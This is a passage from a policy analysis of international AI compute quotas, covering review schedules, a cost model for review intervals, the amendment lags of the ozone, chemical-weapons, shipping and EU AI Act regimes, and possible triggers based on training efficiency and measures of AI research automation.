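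A fixed calendar of quota reviews would help companies plan. A developer that knew the date of the next cut could finish a training run before it or plan a smaller one. Investors in data centres would know when to expect the cut, though not how large it would be. This advantage shrinks as the reviews get closer together. With a review every two weeks, the quota could change six times during a three-month run, and the parties would need a rule on whether runs already under way could continue.

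Fixed dates also settle in advance whether to meet, which matters more between rival governments than inside a central bank. Without a calendar, a state that asks for a review is in effect accusing another of gaining from the old quota. The state that gains has a strong reason to refuse, and in a body that decides by consensus, as the MIRI draft's Executive Council would, one refusal could block the review. With a calendar, a state can no longer block the meeting, but it can still block a new quota. If the parties fail to agree, the old quota stays in force for another interval. At today's pace, with quarterly reviews and a one-month lag, a single failed meeting raises the peak drift from 1.85 to 2.9.

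A fixed schedule might also reduce lobbying. If a review can happen at any time, companies have a reason to press for one whenever their position is strong, and officials have to answer each request. A schedule limits these occasions, but it also lets lobbyists know when to concentrate their efforts, so the net effect is uncertain.

Regular dates also make preparation easier. Each side can collect data on the same timetable, and inspectors can agree on the method before anyone knows which country will benefit from the results. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise training thresholds, which they call a low-tech way to keep them current. They would also let regulators revise the thresholds quickly.

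The EU's AI Act allows its FLOP figure to be updated but sets no schedule for doing so, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act has no automatic formula for updating it either. The paper cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU adopt a periodic review. They would also raise the figure tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, because the compute developers use for their largest models has grown so much. A regular review can therefore loosen a limit as well as tighten it, depending on what the limit is for.

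The Bank of Canada comparison has limits. The bank sets its rate alone, without waiting for another government, and can reverse a mistake at the next meeting. It chose fixed dates for predictability, but could still act between them in "extraordinary circumstances", according to Investment Executive's *Bank of Canada releases tentative schedule for interest rate announcements*.

### The cost of meeting more often

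Each review takes up inspectors' and negotiators' time, and companies must then change their plans. Without these burdens, the parties would hold reviews constantly. A simple model illustrates how the best interval between reviews changes with the pace of progress, but it uses assumed values for the burdens, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

Suppose that each review costs a fixed amount c. Suppose also that the harm from an outdated quota grows with the square of the logarithm of the drift, so that fourfold drift does four times as much harm per month as twofold drift, and eightfold drift does nine times as much. Let s be the speed of progress, defined as the natural logarithm of g, and let h be a constant that converts drift into harm. If there is no decision lag, the log of the drift is s × t at a time t after a review. The average cost per year is then

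c/T + h × s² × T²/3

The first term is the cost of the reviews, which falls as they become rarer. The second is the harm from drift, which rises. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = (3c / (2 × h × s²))^(1/3)

The best interval is therefore proportional to s^(−2/3). If progress becomes ten times as fast, the interval shrinks by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. Reviews become more frequent, but the parties accept more drift before each one, because holding drift constant would require ten times as many reviews.

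If one review is as burdensome as three months of constant twofold drift, the best interval between reviews in the model is 4.5 months at today's pace.

| Pace of efficiency gains | Cheapest interval | Drift by the next review | Interval that holds drift to twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4.5 months | 2× | 4.5 months |
| Three times as fast | 2.2 months | 2.7× | 1.5 months |
| Ten times as fast | 1 month | 4.5× | 2 weeks |

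Economists have tested the same mathematics on shop prices. In *From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices*, Alvarez, Beraja and colleagues (2019) studied firms that pay a fixed cost to change a price, while inflation steadily makes the old price wrong. Their model predicts that, at high inflation, the frequency of price changes rises as the two-thirds power of inflation and the size of each change as the one-third power. The quota model has the same exponents, with drift in place of the size of the price change.

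They checked the prediction against the records behind Argentina's consumer price index from 1988 to 1997, which cover 506 goods. Inflation was almost 5,000% in 1989 and 1,500% in 1990, so prices rose about 50-fold in one year and 16-fold in the next, which is close to MIRI's range for catch-up progress. The frequency of price changes rose with inflation raised to a power between one-half and two-thirds. At low inflation, however, the frequency hardly depended on inflation. In the model, this is because firms were mostly reacting to changes in their own costs. By analogy, if efficiency rose slowly, other events, such as a new state joining the agreement, would probably determine when a quota needed attention.

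The Argentine evidence shows that the formula describes how businesses behave when change is fast and adjustment is costly, not that governments should follow it. A shop loses money when its price is out of date and can correct it alone, whereas a state may benefit from an outdated quota and can block the correction.

The model also leaves out the decision lag. With a one-month lag and the same costs, the cheapest interval is about four months at today's pace and about 20 days at ten times that pace. This is a sixfold reduction, compared with 4.6-fold without the lag. Even on the 20-day schedule, drift would peak at about 13-fold, mostly because of the lag. Spending more on meetings would barely reduce this drift, so the parties would gain more by deciding faster.

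A further weakness is that the model assumes harm stops when the parties cut the quota. A lower quota would limit how many more catastrophically dangerous AI models a state could train, but any trained while the quota was too loose would still exist. Barnett classes both the development of such a model and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

The result also assumes that harm grows with the square of log drift. If harm grew in direct proportion to log drift, a tenfold speed-up would shorten the best interval only 3.2-fold. If drift were harmless up to some level and disastrous beyond it, the interval would have to shrink tenfold. Barnett's account of the danger is closer to this last case, and he adds that there are no clear points of no return from which governments could tell where that level is. He recommends acting early instead of waiting for a clearer signal. For a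 quota, that would mean shortening the interval in proportion to the speed-up, which is more than the two-thirds rule requires.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments find safe ways to use AI systems in policy work, which might make measuring algorithmic progress cheaper and quota decisions faster as AI improves. Rival governments would then have to trust each other's AI systems, or a shared one, to measure progress that AI was helping to produce.

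### Which scenarios a calendar can handle

The three scenarios for automated research place very different demands on the same review schedule. The table shows the drift when each successive quota expires, assuming that the parties review the quota every three months with a one-month lag and that each scenario begins on the day of a measurement.

| Quota expires in month | Steady pace | One-off speed-up that fades | Compounding acceleration |
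|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9× | 5.3× | 1.8× |
| 7 | 1.9× | 3.7× | 2.1× |
| 10 | 1.9× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
| 13 | 1.9× | 2.5× | 3.8× |
| 16 | 1.9× | 2.2× | 9.7× |

If algorithmic progress continues at a steady pace, quarterly reviews keep drift under twofold indefinitely, as long as the parties put each new quota into effect within six weeks. With a shorter lag, reviews could be slightly less frequent. But if the parties needed six months, drift would peak at fourfold, and no review schedule could bring it below 2.5-fold.

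The one-off speed-up causes the most drift at the beginning. The first quota is more than five times too loose when it expires, and drift falls back below twofold only after about a year and a half of scheduled reviews. Adding meetings later in that period would help little, because the pace would already be slowing. The parties would need to act in the first few months, when the evidence of a change was weakest.

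If acceleration compounds, a fixed review schedule looks adequate for the first six months. At month seven, drift is only slightly above twofold, and the parties could easily mistake the excess for measurement error. By month 16 drift is almost tenfold, and the quota they set at month 15 would never catch up. Monthly meetings would only delay this, because by then efficiency is doubling in less time than a decision takes.

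A fixed review schedule could still be useful after it had stopped keeping the quota up to date, because other parts of the agreement change more slowly. The parties would still have to decide how to count inference and experiments, which tests define the capability they want to restrict, and how much drift to tolerate, and they could do this at regular meetings, away from the pressure of a crisis. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare their responses beforehand. Scheduled meetings would be the natural place to agree on those responses and rehearse the procedure.

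The dates would also serve as a backstop. If an official or a formula changed the quota between meetings, the parties would confirm the change or let it lapse at the next scheduled review. A quota that had not changed would still come up for discussion, even if nobody had noticed it was out of date.

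## How quickly existing treaty bodies can change a limit

A fixed schedule works only if the decision lag is short, and several of the calculations above assumed a lag of one month. International bodies usually need far longer. To change a treaty, states usually negotiate an amendment and then each ratify it, which can take years. Some regimes also have a faster route for changing numbers and technical lists, including the treaties on ozone, chemical weapons and ship safety, and the EU's AI Act for its FLOP threshold. Even these routes take three months to more than two years.

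### Ozone: a vote that binds every party

The closest precedent for a compute quota is the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which caps how much of each ozone-destroying chemical a country may produce and consume per year. Article 2(9) lets the parties change these caps by an "adjustment", which no state has to ratify. An adjustment can tighten the limit on a chemical the protocol already covers, or change the weight the protocol gives it. Adding a new chemical requires amending the protocol.

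The process starts with an assessment of the controls, which Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to carry out at least every four years. The parties appoint expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have up to a year to report on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Article 2(9) doesn't say who may propose an adjustment, but it requires the Secretariat to send each proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

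At the meeting, the parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment. Originally, this two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, replaced that condition with two separate majorities, one among developing countries and one among the rest. If a compute quota used the original rule, a state with more than half of the world's compute could block a cut by itself. Under the later rule, the other parties could outvote it, so a leading AI power would have more reason to stay out of the agreement.

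*Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that a decision to adjust a limit binds all parties, so no state can opt out after the vote. Unless the decision sets another date, it takes effect six months after the depositary (the office that keeps the treaty's official records) notifies the parties.

The parties used this procedure in 1995 to tighten the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a group of refrigerants. Each country could add a percentage of its 1989 consumption of older refrigerants to its HCFC allowance, and the parties cut that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. They voted on 7 December 1995 and the change took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The Secretariat must have circulated the proposal by early June 1995, so the process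 took at least 14 months, eight of them after the vote.

Two of those eight months passed before the six-month notice period began. There was a similar delay with the first adjustments, which the parties adopted in London on 29 June 1990. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that they entered into force on 7 March 1991, so the notice must have gone out about ten weeks after the vote.

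An amendment takes much longer than an adjustment. The parties adopted a set of adjustments and an amendment at their 1997 meeting. A United Nations notice put the adjustments on the usual six-month timetable, but states had to ratify the amendment, which entered into force on 10 November 1999, almost 26 months after the meeting.

These delays harm the ozone treaty less than they would harm a compute quota. The protocol schedules its cuts years ahead, so the parties can often change a future limit before it applies. A tonne of a given chemical also does the same damage after a delay, whereas better algorithms could let developers do more with the same compute.

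### Chemical weapons: approval by silence

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals that its inspectors control. Any party can propose a change to the lists, and *Article XV* of the convention gives a deadline for almost every step:

1. The Director-General of the organisation that runs the convention has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 90 days from receipt to recommend that the parties adopt or reject it.
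3. Every party then has 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, the recommendation stands.
4. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties, unless the Council recommends or the Conference of all parties decides on another period.

The 60-day evaluation appears to fall within the Council's 90 days, in which case a proposal that meets no objection takes up to 360 days. If the Council's 90 days began only after the evaluation, the total would be up to 420 days.

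A single objection sends the question to the next session of the Conference, which normally meets once a year and can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. One state can therefore delay a change but cannot block it alone.

The first change to the lists shows how long this delay can be. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents, after an attack with such an agent in the English city of Salisbury. The Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019. If no state had objected, the parties would have approved it in April 2019. But there was an objection, and the Conference adopted the change more than seven months after that, on 27 November. It took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the proposal.

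The convention also limits this procedure to changes to the lists of chemicals and administrative or technical changes to its annexes, with a few parts excluded altogether. Other changes need an amendment conference, which at least a third of the parties must request, and a single vote against an amendment defeats it.

A quota treaty would need a similar boundary between technical and political changes. The parties could class a cut to every state's quota in proportion to efficiency drift as technical, because it restores the restriction they first agreed to. Changing each state's share of the total is political, because one state gains what another loses. Even a proportional cut isn't entirely neutral, since a state that has kept its best methods secret may gain more from each FLOP than the common estimate assumes.

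### Shipping: objections from a large minority

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a date known in advance unless enough governments object. Article VIII of the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets out this procedure for ship safety rules.

Any party can propose a change to most of the technical rules. The IMO circulates the proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it, and two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt it. Governments then have two years to object, unless the Committee sets a shorter period of at least one year. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the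 objection period ends. The whole process therefore takes at least 24 months from circulation.

Governments that object to a change are not bound by it, even if it passes. Shipping can tolerate a few such exceptions because inspectors can check those countries' ships when they visit other countries' ports. A state that opted out of a cut in its compute quota would keep its larger allowance while its rivals reduced theirs, and the rivals would probably withdraw as well. A quota agreement could use the rule that silence counts as acceptance, but it would have to remove the right to opt out.

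### The EU's FLOP threshold

The EU AI Act's procedure is the only one of the four that deals with compute. Under Article 51, the European Commission "shall" amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the article names algorithmic improvements as one possible reason. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty.

The European Commission makes the change by a delegated act. *Article 97* requires it to consult experts from each member state before adopting the act, then notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Either institution has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Under the EU's treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. If both say early that they won't object, the act can enter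 into force at once.

Parliament and the Council granted this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It renews automatically unless one of them objects, and either can revoke it at any time, although acts already in force would remain valid.

On paper, this is the fastest of the four procedures, but by April 2026 the Commission had not used it to change the threshold. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that officials would brief member states on an update that September, and said the threshold was widely seen as outdated. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold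 a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

The three-month period for objections had still not begun by the second Bertuzzi report, more than eight months after the first. The law sets no deadline for the Commission to decide that a change is necessary. A deadline might help, since *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval for doing so.

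The parties also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany want a higher one, to reduce the burden on their own companies, whereas a law meant to cover a fixed level of capability would need a lower one as training efficiency rises. By April 2026 the threshold was based on technology about two and a half years old. In that time, efficiency would have risen about a hundredfold at today's 6.3-fold annual gain, or about sixteenfold at the threefold rate of the older estimates. A quota treaty that stated its purpose precisely would avoid this argument, or at least move it to the original negotiation.

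### What the lags would cost a quota

The table converts each lag into efficiency drift, assuming a doubling time of 4.5 months at today's pace and about two weeks at a pace ten times as fast. It counts only the lag, not the interval between reviews.

| Procedure | Time until the change binds | Drift at today's pace | Drift at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, from notification | 3 months | 1.6× | 100× |
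| EU delegated act, with extension | 6 months | 2.5× | 10,000× |
| Chemical weapons, no objection, all deadlines used | 12 months | 6× | 80 million× |
| Ozone, 1995 change to the HCFC cap | 14 months | 8.6× | Over a billion× |
| Chemical weapons, nerve agents, 2018–2020 | 20 months | 22× | Over a billion× |
| Shipping, fastest route under SOLAS | 24 months | 40× | Over a billion× |

The largest figures have no physical meaning, because nobody expects efficiency to improve ten times as fast as today for a year or more. But they do show that a body using any of these procedures would still be working on its first change long after the quota stopped restricting anything.

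At today's pace, keeping drift within twofold allows 4.5 months for the lag and the review interval combined. Only the EU procedure, when it isn't extended, leaves any of that time for the interval. It leaves about six weeks, not counting the time the Commission needs to prepare the act. Under the ozone treaty's 14-month timetable, drift would reach 8.6-fold even if the body started a new adjustment every day. The 1995 change that followed this timetable cut one figure by about a tenth.

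The parties could compensate by setting each quota for the date it takes effect. With a 14-month lag at a steady pace, they would set it 8.6 times lower than the current measurement suggests. But if the true annual gain were threefold, efficiency would rise only 3.6-fold over those months, and the quota would be more than twice as strict as intended. If the gain were sixteenfold, the quota would be about three times too loose.

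### Where the time goes

The delay has four parts: gathering evidence, negotiating, giving notice so that states can object, and preparing national rules and companies for the change.

| Procedure | Evidence | Negotiation | Notice and objection | National implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Up to a year for expert panels | At least 6 months before the meeting | About 2 months to send the notice in 1995; no objections | 6 months |
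| Chemical weapons | 60 days | About 30 days in the Council | 90 days, or until the next Conference | 180 days, adjustable |
| Shipping | No set time | At least 6 months before the meeting | 1 to 2 years | 6 months |
| EU | No set time | Expert consultation, no set time | 3 to 6 months, or less by waiver | None required |

The parties could do most of the work on evidence before any change is needed. The ozone treaty's expert panels are now standing bodies that work between assessments and build on their earlier reports. A quota body could go further and measure training efficiency every month, using a method the parties had already accepted. The parties would need to agree on the method early, because published estimates differ so widely that each government would prefer the one that suited it. The EU has begun to collect relevant information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter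 #115*, the EU's AI Office gave its advisory forum a review of technical developments, including the automation of AI research, in November 2026.

Negotiation can also begin early. If the treaty stated how much drift the parties would tolerate and what they would cut when it exceeded that level, a review would only have to establish the size of the drift. A permanent council could take up a proposal within days instead of waiting for an annual meeting. That wait caused most of the delay to the nerve agent proposal. But officials use the months before an ozone meeting to check the evidence, consult their industries and get instructions from their ministers. A small state with few AI specialists would need that time more than the United States or China.

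The 1995 ozone notice took two months to reach the parties. The delay protected nobody, because the parties had already voted and could not object. Under a quota treaty, each decision could take effect from the vote.

The six months that the ozone treaty allows after a vote give states time to comply, and no state can use them to withhold its consent. Each state could pass a law in advance binding its companies to whatever quota is in force, so that a new figure would need no new legislation. In the United States, Congress could let an agency issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards, an option that *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends considering for thresholds. The political drawback is that a parliament that passes such a law gives up its say over later cuts. The EU addresses this by keeping the right to revoke any power it delegates.

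Companies would still need some notice, because a sudden cut could make a company abandon a training run it had mostly paid for. If the parties exempted runs already under way, the cut would take months to have its full effect, and companies would hurry to start runs whenever they expected a cut. The parties could instead set monthly quotas, so that a company could finish a run more slowly within its smaller allowance.

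The time to object is harder to shorten because it is often the only protection left for a state that did not vote for the change. The ozone treaty has no such period because states accepted majority decisions when they joined. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept majority decisions on limits to a technology they regard as vital to their security. A majority vote would also mean little with only two leading powers, since each would insist on a veto. The MIRI draft gives each member of its Executive Council a veto.

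A treaty can allow vetoes and still change a limit quickly if it sets a deadline for objections and counts silence as approval, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The EU's waiver also lets the process finish early when everyone agrees. A quota treaty could combine these features. A standing body would publish its measurement and the resulting quota, and the parties would have two weeks to check the figures and two more to object. If none did, the quota would become binding immediately under laws they had already passed. During the lag of about a month, drift would be 1.17-fold at today's pace, which the parties could easily tolerate, and 4.7-fold at ten times that pace.

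No existing treaty body changes limits this fast, and the example assumes that no state uses its veto. To change a quota in well under a month, the parties would have to let someone change it first and ask for their approval afterwards.

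## Triggers that would start a review early

Even a body that could replace a compute quota within a month would need something to prompt a review. This can be a scheduled date or a trigger, which is a measured event or value that starts a review early. Triggers are useful if training efficiency usually improves steadily but might suddenly speed up. However, measured efficiency, the most direct indicator, shows a change only after the quota has already loosened. Any earlier signs would mostly be inside AI companies, and rival governments could disagree about what they mean.

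### The parts of a trigger

A trigger needs an indicator, a level, someone to measure the indicator, someone who may invoke the trigger, and a consequence with a deadline. Drafts tend to leave several of these unspecified. For example, Scher and colleagues allow changes to the training thresholds after their agreement takes effect, but the outline of their plan doesn't include a measured value that would require anyone to consider a change.

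In a complete trigger for a quota, a technical body could estimate every month how much compute a developer needs to match a fixed reference model. If the estimate has halved since the parties last set the quota, the head of the body would call a meeting within a week, and the parties would have to decide within thirty days. Emergency powers would cover what an official could do to the quota during those thirty days.

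The parties should have to meet whenever the indicator reaches the trigger level, as they would for a scheduled review, without a vote or a request from any state. That way, no state has to accuse its rival by asking for a review. The parties could also let any one of them demand a review without such a measurement, perhaps once a year, to cover what the indicator misses.

The right level depends on how long a decision takes. If the parties tolerate a drift of D, a new quota takes L months to come into force, and efficiency doubles every d months, then the trigger has to fire at or below

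D / 2^(L/d)

Suppose a review takes one month and the most drift that can be tolerated is fourfold. At today's doubling time of 4.5 months, the trigger must fire when drift reaches 3.4-fold. If the pace doubled, it would have to fire at 2.9-fold. At ten times today's pace, the threshold would be 0.86-fold, so the review would have to start before any drift had happened, which no trigger based on measured efficiency can do.

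### What measured efficiency shows, and when

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this change. The fifth metric, improvement in compute efficiency, is the yearly percentage reduction in the FLOP needed to reach a given score on capability tests. The paper suggests that companies report it for both training and inference, individually or as an industry average. Of the fourteen, it is the most relevant to a compute quota because it directly measures how quickly a fixed amount of compute comes to allow more capability.

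This measure also has faults that matter more in a treaty than in research. Yearly figures are too infrequent, so a quota body would need monthly or quarterly ones. The tests may saturate, with the best models scoring close to full marks and further progress no longer showing. A precise estimate may require a company to train extra models that it will never use. The measured gain can also depend on the size of the training run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The treaty would therefore have to fix the scale of the test as well as its content.

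Measurement error causes a longer delay. Suppose a body estimates efficiency every quarter, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months, and then the doubling time falls to 2.25 months. The old and new trends move apart by two-thirds of a doubling each quarter, but the typical error in one estimate is almost 0.6 of a doubling, so a single new estimate is weak evidence that the pace has changed. The body fits a line through its estimates since the change and raises the alarm if a line that steep would occur by chance less than 5% of the time at the old pace.

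| Months since the pace doubled | Chance that the test detects it | Actual rise in efficiency | Rise expected at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| 6 | 49% | 6.3× | 2.5× |
| 9 | 82% | 16× | 4× |
| 12 | 97% | 40× | 6.3× |

The body can be fairly confident after about three quarters, when efficiency has risen 16-fold instead of the expected fourfold. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the body knows the old pace exactly, that it starts the line at the right date, and that the errors in different quarters are unrelated. If test questions were leaking into the training data of each new model, every estimate would be wrong in the same direction, and collecting more estimates wouldn't help. The parties also can't count on the faster detection that Ho, Denain and colleagues achieved with simulated benchmark scores, since that method often raised false alarms.

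More frequent or more precise estimates would shorten the wait. Monthly estimates of the same quality would give roughly the same confidence after seven months, and quarterly estimates with a typical error of 1.2 would give higher confidence after six.

The parties could save more time by triggering on drift instead of pace. Suppose scheduled reviews are a year apart and the trigger fires when measured drift since the last one exceeds fourfold. Six months after the pace doubles, true drift is 6.3-fold, and the measurement has about a 79% chance of exceeding fourfold, allowing for errors in both the starting estimate and the new one. A pace trigger would have had a 49% chance of firing by then. At the old pace, the drift trigger would fire wrongly at six months about 21% of the time, but true drift would reach fourfold three months later, so the mistake would only bring a necessary meeting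 forward. A drift trigger also works equally well in all three scenarios, whether the speed-up fades or compounds. However, it doesn't show whether the next review interval should be shorter, and it still fires only after the quota has loosened.

### Signs inside the companies

Automation of research should show up in how companies work before it shows up in the efficiency of their models. Anthropic has published the most explicit measure of this, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index grades research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was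 at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

Epoch AI, which developed the scale, broke AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic then applied the scale to its own work using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists weaknesses that the company acknowledges: no standard method exists for such measurements, and AI systems help judge how much of the work AI has done. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks any frontier developer could reproduce the index with its own data and have a third party validate it.

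An index that rises by about four points a month can pass a trigger level between two quarterly reports. It is also unclear how the index relates to training efficiency. If Claude led half of the work, efficiency might improve twice as fast, or hardly faster at all if the remaining half limited the pace. The index probably gives early warning of faster efficiency gains, but nobody yet knows how early or how large those gains would be.

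OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers, and says that counts of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret.

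The table gives Chan, Padarath and colleagues' judgements of how easy six of their metrics would be to collect and how reluctant companies would be to share them. The timing in the last column is an inference from how each measure works, and nobody has tested it.

| Metric | Ease of collection | Commercial sensitivity | Probable timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Low | Before efficiency jumps |
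| Staff estimates of their productivity gains | High | Low | Before |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Before |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Before |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Unclear |
| Compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | After |

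Headcount is an ambiguous sign of how close a company is to full automation, because human labour may become more valuable just before that point, when the few tasks left to people slow down everything else. A company could keep hiring researchers until shortly before it needed hardly any.

Another of the fourteen metrics, the distribution of compute between activities, suits a quota better than any in the table. Automation would probably shift compute towards internal inference, as AI agents do more of the research. Inspectors who already count a company's total compute for the quota could also count how much of it runs those agents. That would give the parties an early sign of automation that didn't depend on the company's own reports. Inspectors would need a reliable way to tell research agents from other uses of the same chips, which doesn't exist yet.

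### Has the pace already doubled?

A trigger can also use a company's estimate of its overall speed. Anthropic's test is whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. The company estimated that doubling it through staff productivity would take roughly a fortyfold gain, ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that a fivefold speed-up of research labour would be enough, and puts the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about eightfold. A trigger based on staff productivity could therefore start a review at a fivefold gain or a fortyfold one, depending on which estimate the treaty adopted.

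The productivity reports are uncertain. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR cites its own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from productivity surveys. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks substantial acceleration before full automation. A trigger set at full automation could therefore come too late.

Benchmark results conflicted in the summer of 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, Anthropic's own testing suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Its central estimate was that progress at the company had about doubled, according to Globaia, a science-communication group.

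If this estimate is right, a trigger set at a twofold acceleration would have fired. METR cautions that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and is higher than the company's own figure, mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Governments that tested only public models would have measured slower progress at the company.

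A doubling of capability growth also does not mean that growth in training efficiency has doubled. The figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply that better methods and fivefold yearly growth in compute together add about 0.57 units of capability a year. Doubling that total through better methods alone would require efficiency to rise about 170-fold a year instead of sixfold. If the extra growth came from larger training runs, efficiency might not have sped up at all. A quota body would need the company's compute records to tell which had happened. The estimate does weaken the case for assuming that today's pace is steady.

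Companies and researchers also disagree about how much acceleration should count. METR (2025), in its survey of forecasters, set the threshold at more than a threefold rise in the rate of progress. Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. For a quota, a twofold rise is a more useful threshold, because when the pace doubles, the interval between reviews has to halve to keep drift constant.

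### Tests from outside

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It gives early warning because models' ability to do research shows up in it before companies have reorganised their work around them. METR controls the test but needs access to the models. Globaia traces the horizon from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. Chan and colleagues estimate that it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled every three months since 2024.

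The test has almost reached its ceiling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. A trigger set at a week of work would be unusable today because METR could not tell whether a model had crossed it. On another test, which measures whether AI can reproduce published research, the success rate was about 20% in 2024, and the test was saturated fifteen months later. Any treaty that relied on such tests would have to fund harder ones before it needed them.

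The monitored training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues could provide a cleaner measure. If the authorities that approve these runs also gave the finished models a fixed set of tests, they could record the least compute any run needed to reach a given score. The compute figures would come from inspectors instead of outsiders' guesses. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s would finish a 10^23 FLOP run in little more than a day, so the authorities could repeat a standard run every month.

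Such tests detect a better method only after someone has found it, but possibly before developers have used it in their largest runs. They could miss methods that help only at greater scale. They would also miss anything a developer withheld from the monitored site, and a state would have a reason to withhold its best methods if it expected a strong result to cut its quota.

Market prices are harder to manipulate. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also counts the price of renting compute as evidence, reasoning that it should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Anyone can check these prices, but they can move for other reasons. Rents would also rise if a quota made usable compute scarcer, so they would be least reliable as a trigger while a quota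 was in force.

### False alarms and incentives to stay below the level

If a number can trigger a review, the people who produce it have a reason to keep it low. Anthropic's index depends on judgements about whether AI led a task or collaborated on it. If the trigger were 30%, a company at 29% could describe its next few projects as collaborations without falsifying any record. Staff surveys are even easier to skew. The parties could reduce the temptation by having outsiders grade a random sample of the raw records, in line with Anthropic's suggestion of third-party validation. Alternatively, they could make the consequences grow with the indicator, so that no single percentage point matters much.

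Most of the evidence remains under the companies' control. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, warns that an extreme speed-up may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the available data depend on patchy voluntary releases. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or do not specify which indicators to report. They recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports. OpenAI also says the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

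Google DeepMind, for example, has alert levels for both the automation and the acceleration of AI research. FutureSearch notes that the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as "not reached". A treaty could use such levels as triggers, but a company would then decide when its own government had to attend a meeting that might cut its compute.

False alarms are a reason not to set trigger levels too low. A quarterly test with a 5% false alarm rate gives one false alarm every five years on average. That would do little harm if an alarm led only to a meeting, but a lot if it immediately cut every state's quota. The parties could therefore set a low level for collecting more data and a higher one for a full review. They would also have to resist raising the levels if officials grew tired of alarms after a few false ones.

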